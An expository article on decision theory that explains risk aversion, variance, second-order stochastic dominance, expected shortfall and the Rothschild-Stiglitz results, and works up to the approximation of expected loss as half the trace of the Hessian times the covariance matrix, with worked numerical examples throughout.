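# Variance as a local measure of risk: the second-order approximation of risk aversion and second-order stochastic dominance

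## What do loss, risk aversion and variance mean here?

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a certain outcome to an uncertain one with the same average. Someone who would rather keep 100 ducats than toss a coin that leaves either 50 or 150 is risk averse. So is a merchant who pays more for insurance than the average loss on the cargo. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, describes such people's preferences with a curve that assigns a value to each level of wealth. Variance is a simpler tool from statistics, defined as the average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean. Economists and investors routinely use variance to measure risk, although it contains no information about the person who bears the risk.

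Near any point, a smooth curve is close to a quadratic, so a person's dislike of a small risk is approximately a multiple of its variance. Gouriéroux and Lee (2024) state this result for losses in *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition*, and their setting needs only a few definitions.

### Losses, gains and the value of money

A risk here is a random loss Y, where a negative value is a gain. For example, a coin toss for 50 ducats has Y = 50 on one side and Y = −50 on the other. A person who starts with wealth w ends with w − Y.

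Much of the literature uses payoffs, where more is better, instead of losses. As Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) explain in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, changing the sign of every outcome turns a statement about increasing concave functions of payoffs into one about increasing convex functions of losses. The graph of a concave function bends downwards, so each further step adds less than the one before, while the graph of a convex function bends upwards, so each further step adds more.

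The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli distinguished the value of money from its amount in a 1738 paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He imagined a poor man who finds a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal chance, an average of 10,000. He thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both, so its worth must depend on the owner's circumstances. Bernoulli proposed that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, which makes the value of wealth a logarithmic function of its amount.

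Under that rule, a man with 100 ducats should value the ticket at about 1,318 ducats and a man with 100,000 at about 9,545, so the rule implies both of Bernoulli's judgments.

The modern name for such a curve is a utility function, u. Expected utility is the average of u over the possible final levels of wealth, each weighted by its probability, and the theory holds that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. A person with utility function u and wealth w then has a loss function:

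v(y) = u(w) − u(w − y)

The function v(y) = u(w) − u(w − y) is the drop in utility that a loss of y causes, so it is zero when y is zero. Its slope at y is u′(w − y), the slope of u at the remaining wealth, which is positive if more money is better. Its second derivative is −u″(w − y), so v bends upwards exactly where u bends downwards. An increasing concave u therefore gives an increasing convex v.

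If v is increasing, a larger loss is worse. If v is also convex, the second hundred ducats lost hurts more than the first hundred, because it comes out of a smaller fortune. The first assumption is hard to dispute, but the second has known exceptions. Bernoulli described a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and who therefore values the second 2,000 more than many poorer men would. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, a set of lecture notes, describes a 1948 proposal by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who drew a utility curve with a convex stretch in the middle to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone on that stretch seeks risk. The results about variance and risk aversion apply to people whose v is convex throughout.

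The function v is specific to a person and their wealth w, so the same u gives a different v when w changes. Its units are arbitrary, because doubling u doubles v without changing any choice. A single value of v therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing people requires an amount of money or a ratio in which the scale cancels, such as v″(0)/v′(0), the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion.

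### Why a fair coin toss costs something

A player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility stakes 50 on a fair toss. The loss function is v(y) = ln(100) − ln(100 − y), where y is the money lost. It equals 0.693 for a loss of 50 and −0.405 for a gain of 50, so the average is 0.144. The toss harms the player on average, even though the average change in wealth is zero, because losing 50 ducats lowers utility by more than winning 50 raises it.

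The expected loss is E[v(Y)], the average of v over the outcomes. *New Jensen-type inequalities and their applications* (Light, 2020) uses the term this way and represents risk aversion by the convexity of the loss function. The average amount of money lost, E[Y], is a different number, so it is safer to call it the "mean loss". In the coin toss, the mean loss is zero and the expected loss is 0.144.

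The general fact behind the example is Jensen's inequality: for every convex v,

E[v(Y)] ≥ v(E[Y])

The proof uses a straight line that touches the graph of v at the mean loss m = E[Y]. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so v(y) ≥ v(m) + k(y − m) for every y, where k is the slope of the line. Averaging both sides over the outcomes of Y gives E[v(Y)] ≥ v(m), because m is the mean of Y and the term k(Y − m) therefore averages to zero. For a risk with zero mean, the right-hand side is v(0) = 0, so no such risk can have a negative expected loss. The converse also holds, since HET Website explains that a person declines every fair gamble in favour of its average exactly when the utility function is concave.

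An expected loss of 0.144 is in arbitrary units, and the certainty equivalent converts it into money. It is the sure loss c that a person finds exactly as bad as the risk:

v(c) = E[v(Y)]

For the player with 100 ducats, c is about 13.4. Bernoulli reached the same figure by noting that facing the toss is as good as having a sure fortune of √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats. He called such losses in fair games "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". For a player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet, c is about 6.35, because the utility curve bends less at higher wealth.

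The risk premium π is the certainty equivalent less the mean loss:

π = c − E[Y]

The risk premium is the most a person would pay, on top of the mean loss, to be rid of the risk. In a fair toss the mean loss is zero, so the premium equals the certainty equivalent. The two differ in Bernoulli's example of a Petersburg merchant expecting goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, so the mean loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should be indifferent between insuring and not insuring if he owns about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. At that fortune his certainty equivalent is 800 rubles and his risk premium is 300. If he is richer, his premium is smaller and he should let the ship sail uninsured.

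Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, used the premium to compare how risk averse people are. One person is more risk averse than another if the first would pay at least as high a premium to avoid any given risk.

### Variance and covariance

The variance of a risk is V(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²]. For the toss of 50 ducats, each outcome lies 50 from the mean, so the variance is 2,500. For the merchant's cargo it is 4,750,000. Because these figures are in squared ducats and squared rubles, people often quote the square root, the standard deviation, which is 50 ducats for the toss and about 2,179 rubles for the cargo. These calculations don't use the person's wealth or utility function.

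Many risks have several parts. A household may face a loss on its house and another on its savings, and a portfolio has one for each asset. Such a risk is a random vector, a list of random losses Y = (Y₁, Y₂, …). The overall risk depends on both the size of each loss and whether the losses tend to occur together. The covariance of two losses measures how they vary together, and is the average of the product (Y₁ − E[Y₁])(Y₂ − E[Y₂]). It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

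Suppose that Y₁ is either 2 or −2 and Y₂ is either 1 or −1, with eight equally likely cases. In three of them both losses are positive, in three both are negative, and in the remaining two the signs differ. Both means are zero. The variance of Y₁ is 4 and that of Y₂ is 1. The product Y₁Y₂ equals 2 in six cases and −2 in two, so the covariance is 1. The covariance matrix Σ collects these numbers:

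| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Y₁** | 4 | 1 |
| **Y₂** | 1 | 1 |

The variances are on the diagonal of Σ and the covariance is in both off-diagonal entries, so the matrix is symmetric. Σ determines the variance of any linear combination of the losses. For example, the total Y₁ + Y₂ has variance 4 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 7. If the signs had differed in six cases out of eight, the covariance would have been −1 and the variance of the total 3, although each loss would have had the same distribution.

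The variance of a general combination a₁Y₁ + a₂Y₂ is 4a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + a₂², or a′Σa in matrix notation. Since a variance cannot be negative, a′Σa is at least zero for any weights a₁ and a₂. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of a number that is at least zero. Every covariance matrix is positive semidefinite.

### Slopes and curvature

A Taylor polynomial replaces a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial with the same value, slope and curvature there. For a loss function near zero loss, the second-order version is

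v(y) ≈ v′(0)y + ½v″(0)y²

The polynomial has no constant term because v(0) = 0. For the player with 100 ducats, v′(0) is 0.01 and v″(0) is 0.0001. At a loss of 10 ducats the polynomial gives 0.1050, and the true value is 0.1054. The approximation is worse at a loss of 50 ducats, where the polynomial gives 0.625 and the true value is 0.693.

When the loss is a vector, v has a slope in each direction. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each component. The Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives: its diagonal entries describe how v curves as one component grows, and its other entries describe how a loss in one component changes the harm from a further loss in another. The function v(y₁, y₂) = exp(y₁ + 2y₂) − 1, for instance, describes a person to whom a unit of the second loss counts double. At zero loss its gradient is (1, 2). Its Hessian has the rows (1, 2) and (2,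 4), and its second-order Taylor polynomial is

y₁ + 2y₂ + ½(y₁² + 4y₁y₂ + 4y₂²)

For y₁ = 0.1 and y₂ = 0.05 the polynomial gives 0.220, and the function itself gives 0.221.

A smooth function of several variables is convex exactly when its Hessian is positive semidefinite everywhere, just as a smooth function of one variable is convex when its second derivative is never negative. *Derivatives of Risk Measures* (2024) applies this test to measures of portfolio risk, where convexity makes it much easier to find the least risky portfolio. In the example, a′Ha at zero loss equals (a₁ + 2a₂)², which is never negative.

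The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The Hessian H above and the covariance matrix Σ both have trace 5, which for Σ is the sum of the variances. The expected loss from a small zero-mean risk is approximately half the trace of HΣ.

### The disagreement over variance

Risk-averse people differ in how sharply their loss functions curve, so they often rank two risks differently. They all agree that Y is worse than X only when E[v(Y)] is at least E[v(X)] for every increasing convex loss function v. This ordering is called second-order stochastic dominance. Ranking risks by variance does not reproduce it.

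Two zero-mean risks show the conflict. Risk A is a one-tenth chance of losing 90 ducats and a nine-tenths chance of gaining 10. Risk B is a fair coin toss to win or lose 35 ducats. Two people each have 100 ducats. One has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and the other has the loss function v(y) = y + y²/100, which is increasing and convex over all these outcomes.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
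| Variance | 900 | 1,225 |
| Risk premium, logarithmic utility | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Risk premium, v(y) = y + y²/100 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

B has the higher variance, and the person with the quadratic loss function also considers it riskier. The person with logarithmic utility would pay more than twice as much to avoid A as to avoid B, because losing 90 out of 100 is close to ruin. Both rankings are consistent with risk aversion.

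Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, found the same split in general. They listed four plausible meanings of "riskier" for risks with equal means: the risk has extra noise in it, every risk-averse person dislikes it more, it has more weight in its tails, or it has a higher variance. The first three are equivalent. Higher variance is not equivalent to them, because a risk-averse person can prefer the higher-variance risk even when the means are equal.

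Gouriéroux and Lee call variance "not directly appropriate for measuring risk" because the function y² is convex but not increasing in the loss y: it falls as a gain shrinks towards zero. An outcome 10 above the mean therefore adds as much to the variance as an equally likely outcome 10 below it. Variance is still the customary measure of risk, which Rothschild and Stiglitz attribute largely to its long use in statistics as a measure of dispersion, though that history does little to justify the custom.

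## Why does second-order stochastic dominance decide which risk is worse?

Variance ranks every pair of risks. Second-order stochastic dominance ranks only the pairs on which all risk-averse people agree, so Y is worse than X exactly when

E[v(Y)] ≥ E[v(X)] for every increasing convex v

"Increasing" here includes functions with flat stretches. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, points out that allowing only strictly increasing functions gives the same ordering, because adding a tiny multiple of y to a function removes its flat stretches and barely changes the averages.

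For gains, second-order stochastic dominance compares risks using increasing concave utility functions, and the dominant risk is the better one. Writers who study losses use the name "increasing convex order" and rank the worse risk higher.

The function v(y) = y is increasing and weakly convex, so a worse risk never has a lower mean loss. A toss to win or lose 1,000 ducats has a mean loss of 0, so it is not worse in this sense than a sure loss of 1 ducat. Most people would pay the ducat, but someone almost indifferent to risk would take the toss.

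### The threshold test

Nobody can check every loss function one at a time. A much smaller family turns out to be enough: the functions max(y − t, 0), one for each threshold t. Such a function is zero up to t and then rises by one for each further ducat, like the harm to a person who minds only the part of a loss above t. Y is worse than X exactly when

E[max(Y − t, 0)] ≥ E[max(X − t, 0)] for every t

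The quantity E[max(Y − t, 0)] is the expected excess of Y over t. In insurance it is the pure premium of a stop-loss contract, under which the insurer pays the part of the loss above t. So Y is worse than X if stop-loss cover on Y costs at least as much as cover on X for every t.

One half of the proof is immediate. Each kinked function is increasing and convex, so if Y is worse than X, the inequality holds for each of them. For the other half, any v can be built out of kinks. Suppose that a person's harm rises by 1 per ducat while the loss is below zero, by 2 per ducat between 0 and 10, and by 5 per ducat beyond 10. Then

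v(y) = y + max(y, 0) + 3 max(y − 10, 0)

Each kink enters with a weight equal to the jump in slope, and convexity means that no jump is negative. A smooth v has a continuous run of tiny kinks, and v″(t) is the weight on the kink at t. If all the outcomes lie between a and b,

v(y) = v(a) + v′(a)(y − a) + ∫ₐᵇ v″(t) max(y − t, 0) dt

Averaging this over the outcomes of Y, doing the same for X and subtracting gives

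E[v(Y)] − E[v(X)] = v′(a)(E[Y] − E[X]) + ∫ₐᵇ v″(t) (E[max(Y − t, 0)] − E[max(X − t, 0)]) dt

Suppose that Y passes the threshold test. Then the difference under the integral is never negative. Because every outcome is at least a, E[Y] − E[X] is the difference in expected excess at t = a, so it is not negative either. The two assumptions about people make the weights non-negative, since v′(a) ≥ 0 when v is increasing and v″(t) ≥ 0 when v is convex. Every term on the right is then at least zero, so Y is at least as bad as X for every increasing, convex v. A limiting argument extends this result to risks with unbounded outcomes.

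When there are few outcomes, the test is short. The expected excess, as a function of t, is piecewise linear and changes slope only at an outcome, so it is enough to compare the two risks at the outcomes. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) uses the equivalent fact for payoffs. Let P be a fair toss to win or lose 2 ducats. Let Q gain 2 ducats with probability one half, break even with probability one quarter and lose 4 ducats with probability one quarter.

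| Threshold t | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected excess of Q | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Q is never lower, so Q is worse than P for every risk-averse person.

The expected excess over t is also the area, to the right of t, under the curve that gives the probability of a loss larger than s. First-order dominance compares those probabilities at each s, and everyone who prefers smaller losses respects it, including people who seek risk. Second-order dominance compares the areas instead, hence its name. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) gives the mirror image for gains, where the area up to a target is the average amount by which a gain falls short of it.

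### Expected shortfall at every level

Banks and insurers often measure risk by expected shortfall, and the ordering can also be stated exactly in those terms. The expected shortfall at level p (ES_p) is the average loss over the worst outcomes that make up a share 1 − p of the probability. At level 0.9, it is the average over the worst tenth. Guan and colleagues base their proofs on this form of the ordering, in which Y is worse than X exactly when ES_p(Y) ≥ ES_p(X) for every p between 0 and 1. The risks P and Q above both have an expected shortfall of 2 at level 0.5, but at level 0.75 P's is still 2 and Q's is 4.

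The two tests are equivalent because each quantity determines the other. For any threshold t, the average loss in the worst share 1 − p of outcomes is at most t + E[max(Y − t, 0)]/(1 − p), with equality when t is the loss at which that share begins. Expected shortfall is therefore the minimum of this expression over t, so if the expected excess rises at every t, expected shortfall can't fall at any p. Conversely, the expected excess over t is the maximum of (1 − p)(ES_p(Y) − t) over p, so if expected shortfall rises at every p, the expected excess can't fall at any t.

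A bank that reports expected shortfall at a single level has checked only one of the infinitely many conditions for second-order stochastic dominance. Expected shortfall at any level respects the ordering, as do the other families of risk measure that *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists, but comparing two risks at one level isn't enough to establish that one is worse than the other.

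### Variance when the means differ, and when they are equal

A sure loss of 10 ducats has zero variance, while a toss that costs either 0 or 1 ducat has a variance of 0.25. The toss is therefore riskier when measured by variance, yet everyone prefers it because even its bad outcome is better than the sure loss. The function y² is not increasing, and adding 10 to every outcome does not change the variance.

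This defect disappears when the means are equal. Take any convex function φ whose slope never exceeds some number L in size. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. It may fall over part of its range, but φ(y) + Ly never falls, because the added line is at least as steep as φ. The sum is also convex. If Y is worse than X, the definition applies to the sum:

E[φ(Y)] + L·E[Y] ≥ E[φ(X)] + L·E[X]

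When the means are equal, the two linear terms cancel, leaving E[φ(Y)] ≥ E[φ(X)]. The worse risk therefore has the higher average for every convex Lipschitz function, increasing or not. If the outcomes lie between −M and M, the slope of y² is at most 2M in absolute value, so y² qualifies. For unbounded risks with finite variance, one can replace y² beyond ±M by its tangent lines, apply the result and let M grow. Since the means are equal, a higher average of y² is a higher variance, so dominance implies higher variance.

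Once the ordering covers all convex functions, the result takes one line, as in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), where it follows from the convexity of (x − c)² for any constant c. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński give it a geometric form. Translated into losses, their formula is

V(Y) = 2 ∫ (E[max(Y − t, 0)] − max(m − t, 0)) dt

where m is the mean loss and the integral runs over all t. The term max(m − t, 0) is the expected excess of a sure loss of m. It forms a floor under the curve of every risk with that mean, and the variance is twice the area between curve and floor. The formula follows from the decomposition of v into kinks, with v(y) = (y − m)² and a sure loss of m in place of X. If Y has the same mean as X and a curve that is nowhere lower, it encloses at least as much area and has at least as high a variance.

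The area also explains why two different risks with the same mean and variance can never be ordered, a fact in *Environmental Noise Variability in Population Dynamics Matrix Models* (2009). If one curve were nowhere lower than the other and the areas were equal, the curves would coincide, and the risks would have the same distribution. The converse of the variance result fails because a curve can have a larger area without being higher everywhere.

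### Noise and spreads

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that, for two risks X and Y with equal means, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y exactly when Y is X plus noise, and also exactly when Y has heavier tails than X. Y is X plus noise if it has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z averages zero given each outcome of X. They defined heavier tails through mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean.

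P and Q illustrate both. If P produces the loss of 2, a coin toss for a further 2 ducats changes the loss to 4 or 0, and the result is Q. P puts probability one half on a loss of 2, and the same change, as a spread, moves a quarter to 0 and a quarter to 4.

The condition on the noise is stricter than zero correlation. Let the loss R be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability one third. Let Z be −0.4 when R is −1 or 1, and 0.8 when R is 0. Z has zero mean and is uncorrelated with R, and adding it raises the variance from 0.67 to 0.99. But R + Z takes the values −1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so its largest loss is 0.8, compared with 1 for R. A person who minds only losses above 0.8 prefers R + Z. Rothschild and Stiglitz required only zero correlation in early versions of their paper, until the econometrician Arthur Goldberger pointed out the difference.

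The proof of equivalence shows that each condition implies the next and that the last implies the first. By Jensen's inequality, noise makes every risk-averse person worse off. Given an outcome x of X, the average of v(x + Z) is at least v(x), and averaging over x gives E[v(Y)] ≥ E[v(X)]. If every risk-averse person is worse off, the threshold test holds, because the kinked functions are convex. The hard step is to construct a chain of spreads from the threshold test. The last step is easy because a spread is itself a kind of noise, which adds a gamble when the middle outcome occurs, as with P and Q.

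For risks with unequal means, the noise Z may carry an extra loss, so that it averages at least zero, rather than exactly zero, given each outcome of X. Guan and colleagues weakened this condition to require only that Z average at least zero over the scenarios in which X is x or more, for every x. In their example with normal distributions, X has variance 1 and the added loss Z has zero mean and standard deviation σ. The older condition holds only if Z and X are uncorrelated, while theirs holds for any correlation of zero or more. X + Z is worse than X whenever the correlation is at least −σ/2, so both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

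Only people who are risk averse over the whole range of outcomes always agree with the ordering. Rothschild and Stiglitz noted that someone whose utility function is concave in some places and convex in others will like some mean-preserving increases in risk and dislike others.

### Where the ordering came from, and a faulty proof

Several economists reached the ordering at almost the same time. Josef Hadar and William Russell published on it in 1969, as did Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy. Both pairs covered unequal means. Rothschild and Stiglitz credited them with another proof that unanimity among risk-averse people is equivalent to the integral form of the threshold test. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004), in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*, trace the equal-mean ordering back to the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and to a generalisation by Volker Strassen.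 Levy's 1992 survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, dates the earliest uses of stochastic dominance to 1932 and its wide use to 1969 onward.

Rothschild and Stiglitz's construction of the spreads contained an error. They defined a spread by four points, with some probability moving outwards from an inner point on the left and some from a different inner point on the right. A sure outcome has only one point from which to take probability, so no four-point spread can turn a sure loss of zero into a fair coin toss, although the toss is plainly worse.

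The economist Eric Rasmusen found the error in Rothschild and Stiglitz's paper around 1990 while teaching it. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, traced it to a strict inequality that should have been weak. They proposed a three-point spread, which moves probability from one point to both sides. *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* (Rasmusen, 2019) prints Rothschild's reply, which conceded "a glitch in our proof". The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the original paper, rejected Rasmusen and Petrakis's note. In 1997 it published a correction, *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, in which Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) modified the spread and reported that all of Rothschild and Stiglitz's conclusions survived.

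According to Abe, both repairs tried to save the theorem with four-point spreads, and Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that it is false in that form. It holds with three-point spreads. The problem affected only the link to spreads, since unanimity, the threshold test and noise are equivalent however one defines a spread.

Abe's own proof constructs the target distribution step by step. He compares the current distribution with the target, starting from the lowest payoff, and finds the first payoff that needs more probability, the next that has too much, and the next after that which needs more. He moves as much probability as possible from the middle payoff to the outer two while keeping the mean the same, then repeats the process. In his example, the payoffs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 start with probability 0.1 each, and the target puts probability 0.1 on each of the payoffs 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.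 The remaining probability of 0.7 stays on a payoff of 1.

| Payoff | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After one spread | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two | 0.075 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After three | 0.0875 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| After four | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first spread, for instance, moves 60% of the probability on 0.3 to 0.1 and the other 40% to 0.6, a split whose average is still 0.3. The recipe puts probability only on payoffs that belong to at least one of the two distributions, and it stops after finitely many steps for any finite list of payoffs.

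### Higher variance without dominance

Let X lose 3 ducats with probability 0.08 and otherwise gain 0.261, so that its mean is zero. Let Y gain or lose 1 ducat with equal probability. Suppose people have the loss function v(y) = exp(cy) − 1, where a larger c means greater risk aversion.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.78 | 1 |
| Expected excess over 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Expected excess over 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
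| Expected shortfall, worst half | 0.26 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst tenth | 2.35 | 1 |
| Expected loss, c = 0.1 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 |
| Expected loss, c = 2 | 31.8 | 2.76 |

Y has the higher variance, and the person with c = 0.1 finds it worse. The person with c = 2 finds X more than eleven times as bad as Y. In money, the first would pay 0.043 ducats to avoid X and 0.050 to avoid Y, while the second would pay 1.75 and 0.66. For c = 2, nearly all of the harm in X comes from the single outcome of 3, which contributes 0.08 × (exp(6) − 1), or about 32.2. The ranking reverses at a c of about 0.25.

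The two expected-excess curves cross at a threshold of 0.62. Below it, Y's excess is higher than or equal to X's, and above it, X's is higher until both curves reach zero. Y's curve encloses more area, so Y has the higher variance, but its excess is higher only at low thresholds. The expected shortfalls also cross, at a level of about 0.79.

Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that a risk-averse person ranks all risks of equal mean by variance only if their utility function is quadratic. With any other concave utility function, the person prefers the higher-variance risk in some pairs with equal means.

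### What a partial ordering costs

Whenever two curves cross, some risk-averse people disagree about which risk is worse. In the example, a person who minds only losses above 0 prefers X, and one who minds only losses above 1 prefers Y. Second-order stochastic dominance leaves such pairs unranked, so it is a partial ordering. Variance ranks any two risks of equal mean, so its ranking conflicts with the preference of one of these people.

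The problem doesn't arise within some families of risks. Guan and colleagues recall that if X and Y are both normally distributed, Y is worse exactly when its mean loss and variance are both at least as high as X's. The curves of two normal risks with equal means never cross. Outside such families, crossings are common, and one person with extreme preferences can block a ranking that nearly everyone would accept. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a ticket that pays 0.99 ducats one time in a hundred and 1,000 ducats otherwise to a sure gain of 1 ducat. The ticket does not dominate, because someone with the utility function min(x, 1), who places no value on money beyond the first ducat, slightly prefers the sure ducat.

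Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed "almost" stochastic dominance in 2002 to deal with such cases by ranking risks for most risk-averse people instead of all. *Revisiting almost second degree stochastic dominance* gives a counterexample to their main theorem on the second-degree version, then redefines the condition to match unanimity among all risk-averse people except those with "pathological concave preferences". Applying it requires judging which preferences are pathological. Third-order dominance also ranks more pairs of risks than second-order dominance because it considers a smaller class of people.

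Dominance can also be hard to compute. Two risks with finitely many outcomes can be compared by checking only those outcomes, but an investor choosing the best of all possible portfolios faces a separate criterion at each threshold. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński call dominance a model with "a continuum of criteria" and no simple computational recipe. *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport* (2025) develops a numerical method for a relaxed version of optimisation problems that include dominance as a constraint. Guéant shows that when the risk is a vector of losses, comparing every weighted sum of the components is not enough in general to establish dominance.

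Knowing which risk is worse is also not always enough to predict behaviour. James Tobin had complained that critics of mean-variance analysis owed economists a general method that could still predict how choices respond to changes in risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz quoted him and took up the challenge in a sequel, with mixed results, as Chateauneuf and colleagues report. If the risky asset in a portfolio undergoes a mean-preserving spread, a risk-averse investor is worse off, but does not necessarily put a smaller share into it. Similarly, a more risk-averse person will always buy full insurance on terms that a less risk-averse person accepts, but may refuse partial insurance that the other buys, even when the cover reduces risk in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. This does not happen when the cover reduces risk under suitable stronger orderings, but those rank even fewer pairs of risks.

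## How does expected loss reduce to half the trace of the Hessian times the covariance matrix?

Second-order stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of risks unranked because it allows any convex loss function. A small risk involves only losses near zero, where a smooth loss function is almost quadratic. The average of a quadratic depends only on means, variances and covariances.

### One loss

For a small risk Y with zero mean, the second-order Taylor polynomial at zero gives

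v(Y) ≈ v′(0)Y + ½v″(0)Y²

Since v′(0) and v″(0) are fixed numbers, averaging over the outcomes of Y gives

E[v(Y)] ≈ v′(0)E[Y] + ½v″(0)E[Y²]

The first term is zero because E[Y] is zero. For the same reason E[Y²] equals the variance, which leaves

E[v(Y)] ≈ ½v″(0)V(Y)

The slope v′(0) drops out because, to first order, the harm from possible losses and the benefit from possible gains cancel, leaving half the curvature v″(0) times the variance. For the player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility, v″(0) is 0.0001. A fair toss for 10 ducats has variance 100, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.00500, and the exact value is 0.00503. For the toss for 50 ducats, the formula gives 0.125, and the exact value is 0.144.

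### Several losses

When Y is a vector of losses, the gradient g replaces the slope and the Hessian H replaces the second derivative:

v(Y) ≈ g′Y + ½Y′HY

The average of g′Y is g′E[Y], which is zero. That leaves ½E[Y′HY], where the random vector Y stands on both sides of the fixed matrix H. To take the average, one has to bring the two copies of Y together, and two facts about traces make this possible. A single number is a one-by-one matrix, so it equals its own trace. Also, tr(AB) = tr(BA) whenever both products exist, because both sides add up the same products of entries. With A = Y′ and B = HY,

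Y′HY = tr(Y′HY) = tr(HYY′)

The matrix YY′ contains all products YᵢYⱼ. Suppose H has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) and the losses are 0.2 and 0.1. Then Y′HY is (0.2 + 0.05)², or 0.0625. YY′ has the rows (0.04, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01), and the diagonal entries of HYY′ are 0.05 and 0.0125, so its trace is also 0.0625.

The trace is a sum and H is constant, so the average of tr(HYY′) is tr(H E[YY′]). With zero means, E[YY′] is the covariance matrix Σ. Therefore

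E[v(Y)] ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

This is the second part of Lemma 3 in Gouriéroux and Lee, who prove it by the same steps. They assume that v is increasing and convex, but the approximation needs only a smooth v and a zero mean. The first part of their lemma uses convexity to show, by Jensen's inequality, that E[v(Y)] ≥ 0. The approximation is also nonnegative when v is convex, because any covariance matrix is a sum of matrices of the form aa′, and tr(Haa′) = a′Ha ≥ 0.

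Gouriéroux and Lee apply the lemma to forecasting. Economists often split the covariance matrix of a forecast error into parts, one for the news that arrives in each period before the outcome. Because the trace is linear, ½ tr(HΣ) splits in the same way, which gives each period's news a share of the approximate expected loss. For larger errors they propose a different measure, the average logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. This is the expected loss of a person with logarithmic utility whose initial wealth is the forecast and final wealth is the outcome. For small errors it is close to half the variance of the relative error.

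### What a person pays for variance and covariance

With two losses, the formula written out is

½ tr(HΣ) = ½H₁₁V(Y₁) + ½H₂₂V(Y₂) + H₁₂Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

The Hessian thus determines how much each unit of variance or covariance adds to expected harm. A unit of variance in the first loss adds ½H₁₁, and a unit of covariance between the first and second losses adds H₁₂. The covariance has no factor of one half because it occurs twice in Σ.

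Suppose two losses have mean zero, standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, and correlation 0.5. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.04, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The loss function v = exp(y₁ + 0.5y₂) − 1 has a Hessian at zero with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Half the trace of the Hessian times the covariance matrix therefore weights the first variance by 0.5, the second by 0.125 and the covariance by 0.5. Each term is 0.005, so the expected loss is approximately 0.0150. If the losses are normally distributed, the exact figure is exp(0.015) − 1, or 0.0151. Because v depends only on the weighted total y₁ + 0.5y₂, which has variance 0.03, half that variance gives the same approximation. This shortcut also works for a portfolio, whose loss is a weighted total of the losses on its holdings.

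A second person has v = exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) − 2. The harms from the two losses add up, so H₁₂ is zero and the covariance drops out of the formula. The formula gives 0.0250, and the exact figure for normal losses is 0.0252.

The weight on covariance can also be negative. Suppose a third person has v = ln((exp(y₁) + exp(y₂))/2), an increasing, convex function that behaves much like the larger of the two losses. Its Hessian at zero has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). If one loss is already large, a further loss on the smaller side adds little harm, so this person prefers the two losses to occur together.

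| Loss function | Price of covariance | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(y₁ + 0.5y₂) − 1 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) − 2 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| ln((exp(y₁) + exp(y₂))/2) | −0.25 | 0.0088 | 0.0063 | 0.0038 |

All nine figures are within 1% of the exact values for normal losses. The variances are the same in every column, yet the first and third people rank the columns in opposite orders, and the second is indifferent.

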